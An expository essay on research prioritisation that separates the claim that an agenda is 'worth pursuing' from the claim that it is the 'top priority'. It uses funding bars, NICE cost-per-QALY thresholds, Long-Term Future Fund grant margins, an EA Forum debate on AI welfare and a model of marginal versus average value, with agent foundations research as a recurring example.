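# Worth Pursuing or Top Priority: Two Ways to Defend a Research Agenda

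## Two claims that can be made for a research agenda

A research agenda is a set of connected questions and methods that a group of people proposes to work on for years. Proponents of different agendas compete for money and researchers, so they have to defend their agendas, and they can make either of two claims. The first is that the agenda is worth pursuing, meaning that it should do more good than the same money and people would do in their next best realistic use. The second is that the agenda is the top priority, meaning that it ranks above every alternative on some list. The claims sound alike and speakers switch between them, but each requires a different comparison and different evidence.

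It is especially easy to slide from "worth pursuing" to "top priority" in research on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, because with so much at stake almost any useful work can look urgent. One example is agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical research on how an ideal agent should reason and decide. It is one approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Its boldest defenders hold that it is the overwhelming priority among technical approaches to alignment, and that humanity is in deep trouble if too few people work on it. A much weaker position is that the work is interesting and more of it would add value, whether or not something else matters more. Most of the public argument has been about the bold position. Critics answer that other approaches,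 especially direct work on machine learning systems, look significantly more promising. That does not refute the weaker position, because someone can think agent foundations is far from the best agenda in the field and still want three more people to work on it.

Nobody knows the results of research in advance, so both claims are about expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1 in 100 chance of doing 500 units of good, and otherwise doing none, has an expected value of 5 units. Both claims also need a comparison set, the list of alternatives that the agenda has to beat. For "worth pursuing", the agenda has to beat whatever the resources would realistically be used for otherwise. For "top priority", the speaker chooses the list, which may include the other alignment agendas, all research on existential risk, or every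 charitable use of money. A speaker who says only "the most important work" might mean that the agenda is the best in alignment, or might be making the much stronger claim that it is the best thing anyone could fund.

### Working on an idea without believing it

Philosophers of science discuss such judgements under the name "pursuit-worthiness". Much of the discussion starts from Larry Laudan, who in the 1970s distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Duerr and Fischer (2025) explain the distinction in *Rationally warranted promise*. A scientist who accepts a theory treats it as if it were true, and needs evidence for doing so. A scientist who pursues a theory works on it by stating it more exactly, applying it to new cases, and drawing out and testing its consequences. A reasonable hope of learning something is enough to justify this work.

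Whether a theory is correct and whether it is worth pursuing are separate questions. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, takes an example from Allan Franklin's work on the "fifth force", a proposed additional force about 1% as strong as gravity, with a range of around 100 metres. Physicists tested the idea extensively in the late 1980s, and by the end of 1990 they regarded it as refuted. Some of them continued the experiments because the apparatus was already built, another run cost little, and the measurements might still reveal some other departure from Newton's law at short distances. Similarly, a defender of agent foundations doesn't have to show that any existing theory of ideal reasoning is correct, and proving one correct would not settle whether more work on it should be funded.

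Laudan's distinction does not, however, settle which of the two claims for an agenda is at issue, since one can judge pursuit with or without a ranking. Laudan used a ranking. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, summarises his proposal before criticising it: it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it has a higher rate of progress than any of its rivals, where progress means solving problems. Duerr and Fischer object to this use of the rate of progress. General relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 and then revived with great success. If fast progress were a requirement, physicists during those thirty years would have had to judge the theory not worth pursuing. But progress may be slow simply because few people are working on a subject, and that is no reason to keep others away from it.

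Such judgements leave open who is to pursue what, and for which goals. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer (2012) propose a test with three variables: Y is rational in pursuing X exactly when doing so is conducive to the goals in a set Z. X may be a theory, an object of study or a technology, and Y may be one scientist or a whole community. Z may contain only the goals of knowledge and understanding, or practical goals too. The choice of goals matters a good deal for research on existential risk, because an agenda could produce beautiful theorems without reducing the risk. A mathematician might rightly call such an agenda worth pursuing even if a funder who cares about human survival might rightly turn it down.

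Šešelja and colleagues also put a qualifier in brackets before "conducive": "(sufficiently/most/etc.)". Most of the difference between "worth pursuing" and "top priority" depends on which word is chosen. "Sufficiently" requires the agenda to clear a threshold, which several agendas may do at once, while "most" requires it to come first.

Duerr and Fischer make the same distinction in economic terms. An idea has absolute pursuit-worthiness if its expected gains in knowledge are particularly favourable relative to its costs, whatever the alternatives. Comparative pursuit-worthiness is a relation between projects. One should pursue P over Q if and only if P offers the better trade-off between gain and cost. P does so if it promises more for the same effort, or as much for less effort. Usually the projects differ in both gain and effort, and then someone has to weigh the differences.

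Duerr and Fischer ask in a footnote whether research can be judged worth pursuing without any comparison, since even an apparently absolute judgement might rest on an implicit comparison with, say, eating ice cream. They reply that an idea with costs and no benefits isn't worth pursuing, and that nobody needs a rival idea to see this. That is true, but it covers only ideas with no benefits. Nearly every agenda that someone defends has some expected benefit and some cost, and to call the relation between them "particularly favourable" one must have some idea of what else the same resources could achieve.

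*How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) defines the pursuit-worthiness of an idea, taken by itself, as the expected epistemic value of pursuing it minus the expected practical cost. A positive result shows that the research is better than nothing if the cost covers only the direct cost of doing the work, and that it is better than its next best alternative if the cost also includes whatever the same people and money would have achieved elsewhere. The paper quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who already counted among the costs of testing a hypothesis the other ideas that scientists might have gained for the same time, energy and money.

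### Four claims about one project

A numerical example makes the two claims easier to tell apart. A foundation that supports research against pandemics has $3 million to give, and four teams apply. Each team can use exactly $1 million. The foundation could also buy malaria nets, in any quantity, or keep its money. Its staff estimate the expected good that each use of $1 million would do, in some common unit, and assume that the total good is the sum of the good done by each project.

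| Use of $1 million | Expected good |
|---|---|
| Research on better masks | 9 |
| Research on disinfecting air with ultraviolet light | 7 |
| Research on detecting outbreaks from sewage | 6 |
| Malaria nets | 4 |
| Research on forecasting vaccine demand | 3 |
| Leaving the money unspent | 0 |

The foundation should fund the mask, ultraviolet light and sewage projects. The sewage team can truthfully claim that its project is better than nothing, since it does 6 units of good rather than 0. The project is also better than the next best use of its money, since the million would otherwise go to malaria nets and do 4 units of good. It is therefore worth pursuing in the full sense. Whether it is better than a particular rival depends on the rival, since it does more good than the vaccine forecasts but less than the ultraviolet light. The team cannot claim that its project is better than every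 rival, because the mask project ranks first. That doesn't weaken the team's case for funding, though, because the mask project already has its million and cannot use another.

Some of these claims entail others. An agenda that beats every rival on a list beats each named rival on it. If the resources can be left unspent, an agenda that beats their next best use is also better than nothing, because that next best use is worth at least zero. Few of the reverse inferences hold. An agenda can be better than nothing and still worse than everything else, as the vaccine forecasts would be if the money could go only to the uses in the table. Beating a named rival doesn't show that an agenda is worth pursuing either, because the rival may be useless or harmful.

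The most tempting mistake is to infer that a project is worth pursuing because it is the best of all. That follows only if the list includes doing something else entirely with the money, and a ranking of pandemic projects or alignment agendas does not. Suppose that next year's applicants are weaker, and that the four research projects are worth 3, 2, 1 and −1 units, while malaria nets are still worth 4. The leading project is clearly the top priority in pandemic research, but the foundation should buy nets. Or suppose that every project carries such a serious risk of releasing a dangerous virus that even the best is worth −1. That project still ranks first, but funding it would be worse than doing nothing.

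Nyrup states a similar condition in terms of decision theory. An item is "minimally pursuit worthy" if pursuing it would not lower expected utility compared with leaving the world as it is. It is "absolutely pursuit worthy" if pursuing it has the highest expected utility of all the available actions, or if it belongs to a set of items that it would be best to pursue together. Anything absolutely pursuit worthy is also minimally pursuit worthy, as long as at least one available action, such as doing nothing, would not lower expected utility. Duerr and Fischer use "absolute" to mean "without comparing", whereas Nyrup uses it for what comes out best in a comparison.

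Nyrup's clause about sets matters for anyone who funds more than one thing. The sewage project ranks only third, but it counts as absolutely pursuit worthy because the best way to spend $3 million includes it. In this example, a project belongs to the best package exactly when it beats the next best use of the money. But for a person with only one career, the next best use of those years is the best of the other options, so an agenda that beats it beats them all. "Worth pursuing" and "best of all" are then the same claim, as long as the list contains everything the person could do instead.

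Evaluating theories as a package can even reverse their ranking. Šešelja and colleagues describe a funder with four candidate theories. Judged individually, the first and third look most promising, the second somewhat less so, and the fourth poor. The third would use up the entire budget, but the funder can afford the first and second together. The funder may do best to back those two, even though the third ranks above the second. A theory's high rank is therefore a reason to fund it only when the funder knows which other theories it would crowd out.

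They also point out that there may be no single top priority. If one theory has more explanatory power, another is easier to test, and nobody has grounds to prefer either criterion, the two are incomparable, and neither is better than the other. A claim that either is the top priority then fails, though both may be well worth funding.

### What "top priority" can mean

Even when the comparison set is fixed, "top priority" can mean several things. It may mean that an agenda has the largest total value, meaning all the good it does with the resources it has. It may also mean that an agenda has the largest marginal value, meaning the extra good that one more researcher or dollar would do. A mature field can easily have more total value than a small, neglected one, even though the next dollar would do more good in the neglected field. In the foundation's table, the mask project has the largest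 total value, but a fourth million spent on it would achieve nothing.

Priority can also mean being done first. In a passage that Nyrup quotes, Peirce advised scientists to test early any hypothesis they could quickly reject if it were false, and added that improbability can itself be a reason to try a hypothesis. An implausible idea that can be ruled out in an afternoon may therefore be tested first even if it is the least valuable one on the list, while a very important question may be able to wait twenty years without harm.

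By "top priority", some people mean the agenda that should get the largest share of resources, which depends heavily on what things cost. A theorist may offer the best return on the next dollar in physics and need only a salary, while a particle accelerator takes a large part of the budget. An agenda may also be the top priority for a particular person. Šešelja and colleagues distinguish what is worth pursuing for an individual from what is worth pursuing for a community. A scientist can think a rival theory well worth somebody's time and still be right to work on a different one, because of training, ethical objections or career. They use the distinction to argue against the assumption, which they find in Thomas Kuhn among others, that a science will explore several theories at once only if its members disagree about which is best. Scientists may fully agree that three theories deserve work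 and divide the work among themselves. So when an experienced researcher says "this is the most important thing I could be doing", a student with different skills learns little about what to do.

### A debate about 5%

A 2024 vote on AI welfare shows how unclear the word "priority" can be. It was held on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. AI welfare concerns the possibility that digital minds could feel pleasure or pain, or otherwise fare well or badly in ways that matter morally. From 1 to 7 July, several hundred users placed an icon on a scale to show how far they agreed that "AI welfare should be an EA priority".

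In *Announcing AI Welfare Debate Week (July 1-7)*, Toby Tremlett (2024) defined "priority" to mean that 5% of unrestricted talent and 5% of unrestricted funding should go to AI welfare, where "unrestricted" means open to the movement's usual way of choosing between causes. This definition falls between the two claims that people usually make for an agenda. It is far stronger than the claim that further work on AI welfare is worth pursuing, but it doesn't require AI welfare to be the best cause, since as many as twenty causes could each have 5%.

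Readers of the announcement saw the problem at once. One calculated that if the 5% applied to the coming year, the movement would have to find ways to spend about $10 million on AI welfare by the end of 2025. The reader noted that this might be very hard in practice, even for someone who thought more work at the current margin was highly valuable. Another reader imagined a voter who strongly favoured 3% and strongly opposed 5%. Taken literally, the question placed that voter at the far "disagree" end, next to people who wanted nothing to do with the cause. Tremlett suggested treating half-agreement as a vote for some share below 5%. The reader replied that others would not know what such a vote meant, but Tremlett kept the wording because many people had already voted.

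People disagreed about what the 5% was a share of. The Forum user JWS (2024), in *Making AI Welfare an EA priority requires justifications*, took the number literally. JWS counted as the movement's members the 8,983 people who had made a lifetime pledge to give through the organisation Giving What We Can, so 5% of its talent was about 449 people. A commenter with survey data thought this much too high, because many of those people were retired, or earned money to donate, and could not do the work themselves. Counting only the staff of effective altruist organisations gave about 67. Estimates of the money varied as widely, and the discussion under JWS's post worked from about $50 million a year.

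JWS did not dispute the weak claim and was glad to see a few researchers funded, but objected to taking hundreds of assistants and $49 million from other causes, which JWS thought nobody had justified that week. Work can be interesting and potentially valuable without being a priority in the sense that was up for a vote. One commenter admitted to having overlooked the 5% and judged only whether the field deserved more effort in general. The commenter called this a "motte and bailey", the name for defending a bold claim by retreating to a modest one. The phrase usually describes an opponent's tactics, but here the commenter applied it to their own private reasoning.

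Early in the week, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the welfare of digital minds could wait until humanity had aligned, superintelligent advisers to help with it, and that resources should meanwhile stay with AI safety. His argument is consistent with the problem being enormous, since he denied only that it should come first. The reply in the comments was that within a few decades digital minds might be so deeply involved in human society that the arrangements would be extremely hard to undo.

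The 558 people who voted were spread across the scale. Their votes are hard to interpret because a vote against the statement could come from someone who thought the whole field was a waste of money, someone who wanted to triple it, or someone who wanted to leave it for later.

The next such event had a better question. In the EA Forum's *Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week*, from 7 to 13 October 2024, users voted on whether an extra $100 million would do more good in animal welfare than in global health. The 564 votes averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement). The statement specified the rival cause, the sum and that the money was additional, so a voter could hardly confuse it with a claim about total value or a fair share of the budget. The claim was also narrower than it may have seemed to voters, since someone could fully agree with it and still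 think the $100 million should go to some other cause.

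## What "worth pursuing" is measured against

An economist might object that the difference between the two claims disappears as soon as one remembers that resources are limited. The argument runs like this:

1. Money and working years that go to one agenda cannot go to another.
2. Pursuing an agenda therefore has an opportunity cost, the value of the best use given up.
3. An agenda is worth pursuing only if it does more good than the best use given up.
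4. An agenda that does more good than the best use given up does more good than every rival.
5. So anyone who calls an agenda worth pursuing has already called it the top priority.

Steps 1 to 3 are correct, but step 4 wrongly treats the best use given up as the best of all the rivals. When the pandemic foundation paid for the sewage project, it gave up malaria nets, not the better mask project, which received its million anyway.

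Someone does have to compare all the rival uses of the money to know what it would otherwise have bought, as the economist may point out. But that comparison produces a single number, the funding bar, which other people can use without repeating the work. In the same way, a shopper can decide whether a coat is worth its price without knowing what every other customer would pay for it.

### Where the money runs out

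A funding bar is the lowest expected value per unit of cost that a funder will pay for. Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, derived it for a government agency that wants the greatest total benefit from a fixed budget and a list of independent projects. The agency should divide each project's benefit by its cost, rank the projects by this ratio, and fund them from the top down until the money runs out. Their example has five projects and a budget of 70. The last two columns show what happens if the budget is 30 or 90 instead.

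| Project | Benefit | Cost | Benefit per unit of cost | Budget 70 | Budget 30 | Budget 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | all | all | all |
| B | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | all | half | all |
| C | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | two thirds | none | all |
| D | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | none | none | half |
| E | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | none | none | none |

With a budget of 70, the agency pays for A and B in full and has 20 left, enough for two thirds of C. The total benefit is 180, the most this budget can produce. C is the last project to get any money, so the bar is C's ratio, 2.0. This is also the value of extra money to the agency, because one more unit of money would go to C and produce 2 more units of benefit.

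Suppose a new project, F, costs 10 and would produce 22. The agency can compare its ratio of 2.2 with the bar and accept it, because the 10 will come out of C, whose output will fall by only 20. A and B are both better than F, but they lose nothing, so F's proposers don't need to mention them. If the new project were instead G, which also costs 10 but would produce only 15, the agency should refuse it.

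A different budget can reverse both verdicts, even though F and G stay the same. With 90 to spend, the agency can fund half of D, and the bar drops to 1.0. The money for G would now come from D, which would lose only 10, so the agency should accept G. With 30 to spend, the bar rises to 2.5 and the agency should refuse F. New rivals can have the same effect as a smaller budget. If two more projects as good as A appeared while the budget stayed at 70, C would get nothing. So the economist is right that a project's worth depends on its rivals, but it depends on them only through the bar.

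*Cost-effectiveness thresholds in health care* (Culyer, 2015) uses a bookshelf to describe the same procedure for countries choosing which treatments their public insurance should cover. Each book is a treatment. Its height is the health it produces per dollar, and its thickness is its total cost. The books are ordered from tallest to shortest, and the buyer takes them in that order until the budget is gone. Nearly all the treatments left on the shelf work, so showing that a treatment works doesn't show that the insurance should pay for it. An advocate could compare the treatment with individual rivals, but Culyer calls comparison with the threshold "less cumbersome".

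The test is exact only if the agency can fund part of a project, such as two thirds of it. Suppose it has a budget of 70 and must fund each project fully or not at all. Funding A, B and D then yields a benefit of 160, and so does funding B and C. The first option funds D and leaves out C, although C produces twice as much benefit per unit of cost. The choice now also depends on which projects fit together, as it did for the funder with four candidate theories. The problem shrinks when each project is small compared with the budget, as most research grants are.

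Real budgets also contain old mistakes. Suppose the agency committed 40 of its 70 to E years ago, for political reasons. If G's proposers could get some of that money released, G would do twice as much good with it as E does, though B would do even more. Culyer distinguishes a "first best" threshold, for a list drawn up from scratch, from a "second best" threshold, based on what a new treatment would actually displace. He generally prefers the second-best threshold for decisions about an existing package. G is then worth pursuing if the money would otherwise stay with E, but not if the agency is realistically prepared to move it to B.

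### A fund that described its margin

Funders seldom show outsiders where their cutoff for funding falls. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants from 2017 to 2026, mostly for work on risks from AI, was an exception. Its managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved it if the average score passed a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and then 2.5 until July 2023. By August 2023 it had reached 2.9, because the fund was getting more good applications and less money from donors. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who worked on the fund, then ranked six months of applications by score and calculated how far down the list various sums would reach. To protect the applicants, they combined real applications into fictional ones.

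| Money for six months | Score threshold | A grant the fund might add at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | well above 2.9 | A year for a computer science graduate to look for new ways in which AI models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | A year for a machine learning researcher to develop a new way of interpreting models ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | A Spanish translation of a series of blog posts about this century's importance ($15,000) |
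| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science graduate to move into agent foundations ($85,000) |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | Travel to present an alignment paper that the managers did not think very useful ($2,000) |

The agent foundations grant would have cleared the funding bar in mid-2022 but not a year later, so the same proposal can be worth funding one year and not the next. The example is weak evidence about the agenda as a whole, because the imaginary applicant had little to show for an earlier grant to learn about machine learning safety. Zhang and Parikh also said they would not fund a project they expected to do net harm, however much money they had. If money were unlimited, the bar would fall to zero, and "worth pursuing" would mean only "better than nothing".

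The managers' scores only roughly measured value per dollar. The managers were mostly estimating the chance that an application would reach the threshold, and they took less care over applications that were clearly above or below it. The examples near the threshold are therefore more informative than those at the top of the table. This approach also shows that a fund can give away millions of dollars without deciding which grant is best.

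In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published another fictionalized list, this time of applications it had narrowly refused for lack of money. One researcher wanted $25,000 to spend four months on how Australia could cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. Another wanted $130,000 for a year of independent research on AI alignment. According to a reply under the post, the grants just above the bar looked similar in quality. Parikh asked donors to give more if they thought these projects were better than their "next best option", and less if they did not. A donor could make that comparison without believing that either project was the most important work in the world.

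A reader of the November list asked whether the fund ever offered applicants less than they wanted. It did so fairly regularly. If an applicant accepts 80% of the original sum for the same work, the work's value per dollar rises by a quarter, which may be enough to clear the fund's bar. But many applicants had other jobs open to them and found a 20% cut unattractive. Whether a project is worth funding therefore depends partly on its price, which depends on what the applicant would otherwise do.

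The Long-Term Future Fund repeated the exercise in late 2024 with a mix of applications it had narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected. The sums ranged from $6,000, for a programmer to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable code, to $175,000, for three years of doctoral work on predicting the behaviour of AI systems. The post didn't identify the successful applications, and a reader complained. But donors didn't need to know which had succeeded, because extra money would fund more projects of roughly this kind.

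### The price of a year of health

Health services have gone further and set the bar as an official number. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises which treatments the National Health Service should pay for. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health or a longer period in poorer health. In spring 2026, NICE raised its standard threshold for medicines from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. The threshold is a maximum cost per QALY, so raising it lowers the bar. A treatment that once had to produce between 33 and 50 QALYs per £1 million now has to produce between 29 and 40.

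Bean, Monteil and Hewitt note in *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds* that the committees applying the threshold may choose an acceptable figure within the range. They don't have to rank a new cancer drug against insulin, hip replacements and everything else the health service buys. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year under the new range, on top of the roughly 70 it already recommends. Those extra medicines would be just as good under the old range, but NICE would not recommend them.

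The number came from ministers, who gained the power to set NICE's standard threshold under regulations that the UK government (2026) brought into force on 24 March. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, object that the threshold should equal what the health service gives up when it pays for something new. Studies using several methods put that at about £13,000 per QALY, or 77 QALYs per £1 million. If so, spending £1 million on a drug at £30,000 per QALY gains 33 QALYs for the patients who take it and loses 77 for other patients. NICE's early advisers chose the original range by judgement, before such estimates existed, and the government raised it after pressure from drug companies and from the United States in trade talks.

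The government also hopes that higher prices will bring investment by drug companies, a benefit that QALYs don't measure. If one counts only health, though, a medicine can meet NICE's threshold and still do less good than whatever it displaces. Thresholds in other countries can be much further off. Culyer reports that, under the World Health Organization's guidance, a treatment in Tanzania counted as relatively cost-effective at up to about $7,300 per year of healthy life, but one estimate put what the country could afford at $45 to $912.

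### Bars in AI safety

In 2023 GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health, required a charity to do at least ten times as much good as giving cash to poor people, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond Cost-Effectiveness* (2023). Nobody has published a comparable figure for AI safety research, and the value of a theorem about ideal reasoning is much harder to compare with that of cash.

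AI safety funders say they have a bar and turn down useful work that falls below it. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the foundation Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026. It still planned to refuse many proposals, "even good ones". It was also encouraging its grantees to ask for more, so the growth doesn't show that the bar has fallen.

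Commenters on another 2026 post, Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, discussed this difference between useful and fundable. One named five organisations that could each absorb an extra $10 million in ways that were "net positive in expectation", and asked why they still needed money. A staff member replied that groups may be able to spend more in net-positive ways, "but not above our ROI bar on the current margin". The staff member added that some organisations might want a wider range of donors, and others might be waiting because Coefficient Giving lacked the staff to investigate them. An organisation may therefore go without money even though nobody has judged it to be below the bar.

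The staff shortage also affects how the bar should work. According to the same post, when the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. The realistic alternative to making a grant is therefore often delay, so spending the money gives up little, while using grantmakers' time gives up a lot. Weinstein and Zeckhauser's method allows for several scarce resources, each valued by what it could achieve elsewhere, and a project has to produce enough to justify its use of all of them. A grant of $10,000 that takes as long to investigate as one of $1 million could fail this test even if it would do a great deal of good per dollar.

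Different funders also have different bars. Benjamin Todd (2024), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, listed kinds of work that Good Ventures had stopped funding or would not fully fund. He had just helped recommend grants for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and estimated that groups outside Good Ventures' scope had faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in that round. A group could therefore be refused money even if it would have done twice as much good per dollar as one that Good Ventures funded. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates a larger difference. It says the organisation can typically recommend projects to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Both estimates come from people trying to attract donors, and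 neither post shows the calculation, but they agree on the direction.

Todd also gave most agent foundations work as an example of what Open Philanthropy had judged to be below its bar, and added that Open Philanthropy was not infallible. Even if the judgement was right, it was about one funder's bar at one time, and funders' bars may soon change a lot. EA Funds, which replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, cites an estimate that fortunes made in AI could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. If the number of good projects grows more slowly than the money, agendas that funders now refuse will become worth funding.

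### Who needs which claim

A funder with money for many projects needs to know where the bar is, and some funders use rankings to find it. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF*, Parikh describes Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme in which evaluators rank projects by priority and funders choose how much to rely on each evaluator. But an applicant to such a programme only has to rank high enough to be funded before the money runs out.

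A researcher has only one career, so they need to rank their options, but only the few that are really open to them. Parikh and the other managers, for example, closed the fund partly because they had other things to do that felt "more impactful than direct grantmaking". He evidently still thought the grants worth making, since a quarter of the remaining money went to the new fund, which he agreed to advise.

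A critic who wants an agenda closed has to show that it falls below the bar, not just below a rival, and needs some idea of where the money and people would go. Culyer points out that a health service can improve health by dropping a treatment that works, but only if it spends the money on something that produces more health. If the researchers who left agent foundations took ordinary software jobs, closing the agenda could do harm even if it had been among the weaker ones in the field.

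Effective altruist organisations mostly compare projects within a single cause, such as global health or AI risk. A funder can use a bar based on such comparisons to decide how to spend an AI safety budget, but not whether to increase it. For that, someone has to estimate what the extra money would have done for other causes. NICE likewise leaves it to the government to decide how much the country spends on health.

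### When nobody knows the bar

A rough idea of the bar is often enough. Someone unsure whether the right figure for the English health service is £13,000 or £35,000 per QALY can still approve a treatment that costs £10,000 per QALY and refuse an ordinary one that costs £50,000. The uncertainty matters for a treatment at £20,000, which is good value only if the higher figure is right. If research projects differ in value as widely as some people believe, many will lie well outside the doubtful range.

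When there is no figure, one can compare a proposal directly with projects that only just received money or only just missed it, as the Long-Term Future Fund's lists allowed donors to do. Someone proposing a year of work on agent foundations could ask whether it would do more good per dollar than the four months on Australia and nuclear war. The question is hard, but it involves comparing two projects rather than hundreds. How reliable the answer is depends on how well the fund judged which applications were near the bar.

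The economist's objection still applies when a speaker has neither a figure nor a marginal project to point to. Someone who calls an agenda worth pursuing but cannot say what it would displace has shown at most that the agenda is better than nothing. To answer the objection, they need to say what it would displace, but they don't need to rank the agenda above every rival. For example, someone who wants three more people to work on agent foundations can say what those people would probably do instead, perhaps take engineering jobs or join another alignment team, and argue that this would be worth less.

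## Total, average and marginal value

The case for having three more people work on agent foundations depends on what those three would add, and the record of the people already there can be a poor guide to that. If V(n) is the total value an agenda produces with n researchers, its average value is V(n)/n and its marginal value is V′(n), the slope of V at n, which is roughly what one more researcher would add.

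Whether the field should exist depends on how its total value, V(n), compares with what all n people would achieve elsewhere if it closed. Average value shows whether the field has achieved enough per researcher, which a funder might ask when reviewing ten years of grants. Whether the next researcher should join depends on marginal value, not total or average value. A funder deciding whether to pay for one more post should also compare marginal value with its funding bar.

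The website Effective Altruism Concepts gives an example in which a thousand people have each produced 10 units of value in an area, but one more person would add only 5. A newcomer who expects to add 10 because everyone else did will overestimate their contribution by a factor of two, and may turn down another job in which they would have added 7. Marginal value is usually lower than average value because each new person usually adds less than the one before, but it is higher when each new person adds more.

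### Two agendas

Suppose that an agenda's value is V(n) = S ln(1+n), where n is the number of researchers and S is the agenda's scale. The slope is S/(1+n), so an extra researcher adds less value as the agenda grows. Suppose also that agenda A is large and well staffed, and that agenda B is a tenth as important and has nine researchers.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, S | 1,000 | 100 |
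| Researchers, n | 199 | 9 |
| Total value | 5,298 | 230 |
| Average value | 26.6 | 25.6 |
| Marginal value | 5 | 10 |

A has 23 times the total value of B and a slightly higher average value per researcher, but the next researcher would do about twice as much good in B. Advocates of A can truthfully say that the world would lose far more without A than without B. If A closed and all its researchers moved to B, the combined value of the two agendas would fall from 5,529 to 534. Advocates of B can truthfully say that a newcomer should join B, and that B should exist, because closing it and moving its nine researchers to A would lower the combined value to 5,342.

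Moving nine people from A to B makes the two marginal values almost equal, at 5.24 in A and 5.26 in B. The combined total rises by only 18 units, or 0.3%, but the nine people together add 64 units in B, about 40% more than the 46 they would have added in A. A move that makes someone's career much more valuable may therefore barely change the results of the whole field.

The advice to join B because it is the top priority at the margin is also good only if a handful of readers follow it, since a large audience acting on it all at once would lower the combined total. If 22 people move to B, the total ends up slightly lower than if nobody had moved, and if 50 move, the loss is about 108 units.

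After the nine researchers move, the average is 27.6 in A and 16.4 in B. A reviewer who relied on these averages would conclude that the move was a mistake and send people back to A, even though the combined total is now the highest that 208 researchers can achieve.

### When the margins are equal

If an extra researcher would do more good in one agenda than in another, moving a researcher from the second to the first would raise the total value. When no such move would raise it further, the marginal values are equal, apart from small differences because researchers come in whole numbers. In a well-allocated field, therefore, no agenda is the top priority at the margin.

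This can be true even if everyone agrees that one agenda matters far more than another. With the logarithmic curve, the best allocation makes 1+n proportional to S, so A should have about ten times as many people as B. A would then be the top priority in both total value and number of people, but a newcomer with no special skills would add about as much value by joining either agenda.

Agendas that nobody works on are an exception. The first researcher on an agenda with S = 4 would add less than 4 units there but could add more than 5 in A or B, so the agenda should stay empty. Someone with unusual skills may also have a personal top priority, even in a perfectly allocated field.

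Anyone who calls an agenda the top priority at the margin is therefore saying that the field has put its people in the wrong places. That may well be true, since the agenda may be new, unfashionable, or outside what the main funder pays for. But they should be able to explain why other people have passed up such a good opportunity, which someone defending the agenda's total value doesn't have to do.

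### Where the logarithm comes from

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for the logarithmic curve in 2014 in a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He started with a single problem that people will solve completely once they have put in enough work, and not at all before then. Nobody knows how much work is enough, even to the nearest power of ten. It might be anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, say, with a 25% chance for each tenfold range. Going from 10 years of work to 20 then adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. Every doubling adds the same value, so total value grows logarithmically with the amount of work.

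In general, if the required work lies between x and y years, the chance of success within z years of work is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x). The chance that a particular extra year will solve the problem is proportional to 1/z. In the example, it is about 1 in 90 after 10 years of work and 1 in 9,200 after 1,000. Someone who has seen 1,000 years of work fail should raise the second figure to about 1 in 4,600, because the failure has ruled out the easier half of the range.

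For a field with many problems, Cotton-Barratt assumes that their difficulties range fairly evenly over several powers of ten, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Suppose a field has ten problems that take a year each, ten that take 10 years and ten that take 100, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten answers take 10 years of work, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. The curve stays roughly logarithmic if they start with the problems that offer the most value for effort instead, or even if they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them in parallel.

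It is only rough, though. In one of his spreadsheet examples, a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, and people work on all of them at once. If returns were logarithmic, doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the marginal return, but here it falls only by a factor of about 1.4. With 200 such problems, which cover a wider range of difficulty, the factor is 1.9.

The empirical support for logarithmic returns is thin. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grow exponentially, which is the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States follow the same pattern. But steady output from rising spending could have several causes, and Cotton-Barratt concedes that it is unclear how far the exhaustion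 of easy discoveries explains the drug figures. He also reports work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. Counting contributors or discoveries is also a crude way to measure value.

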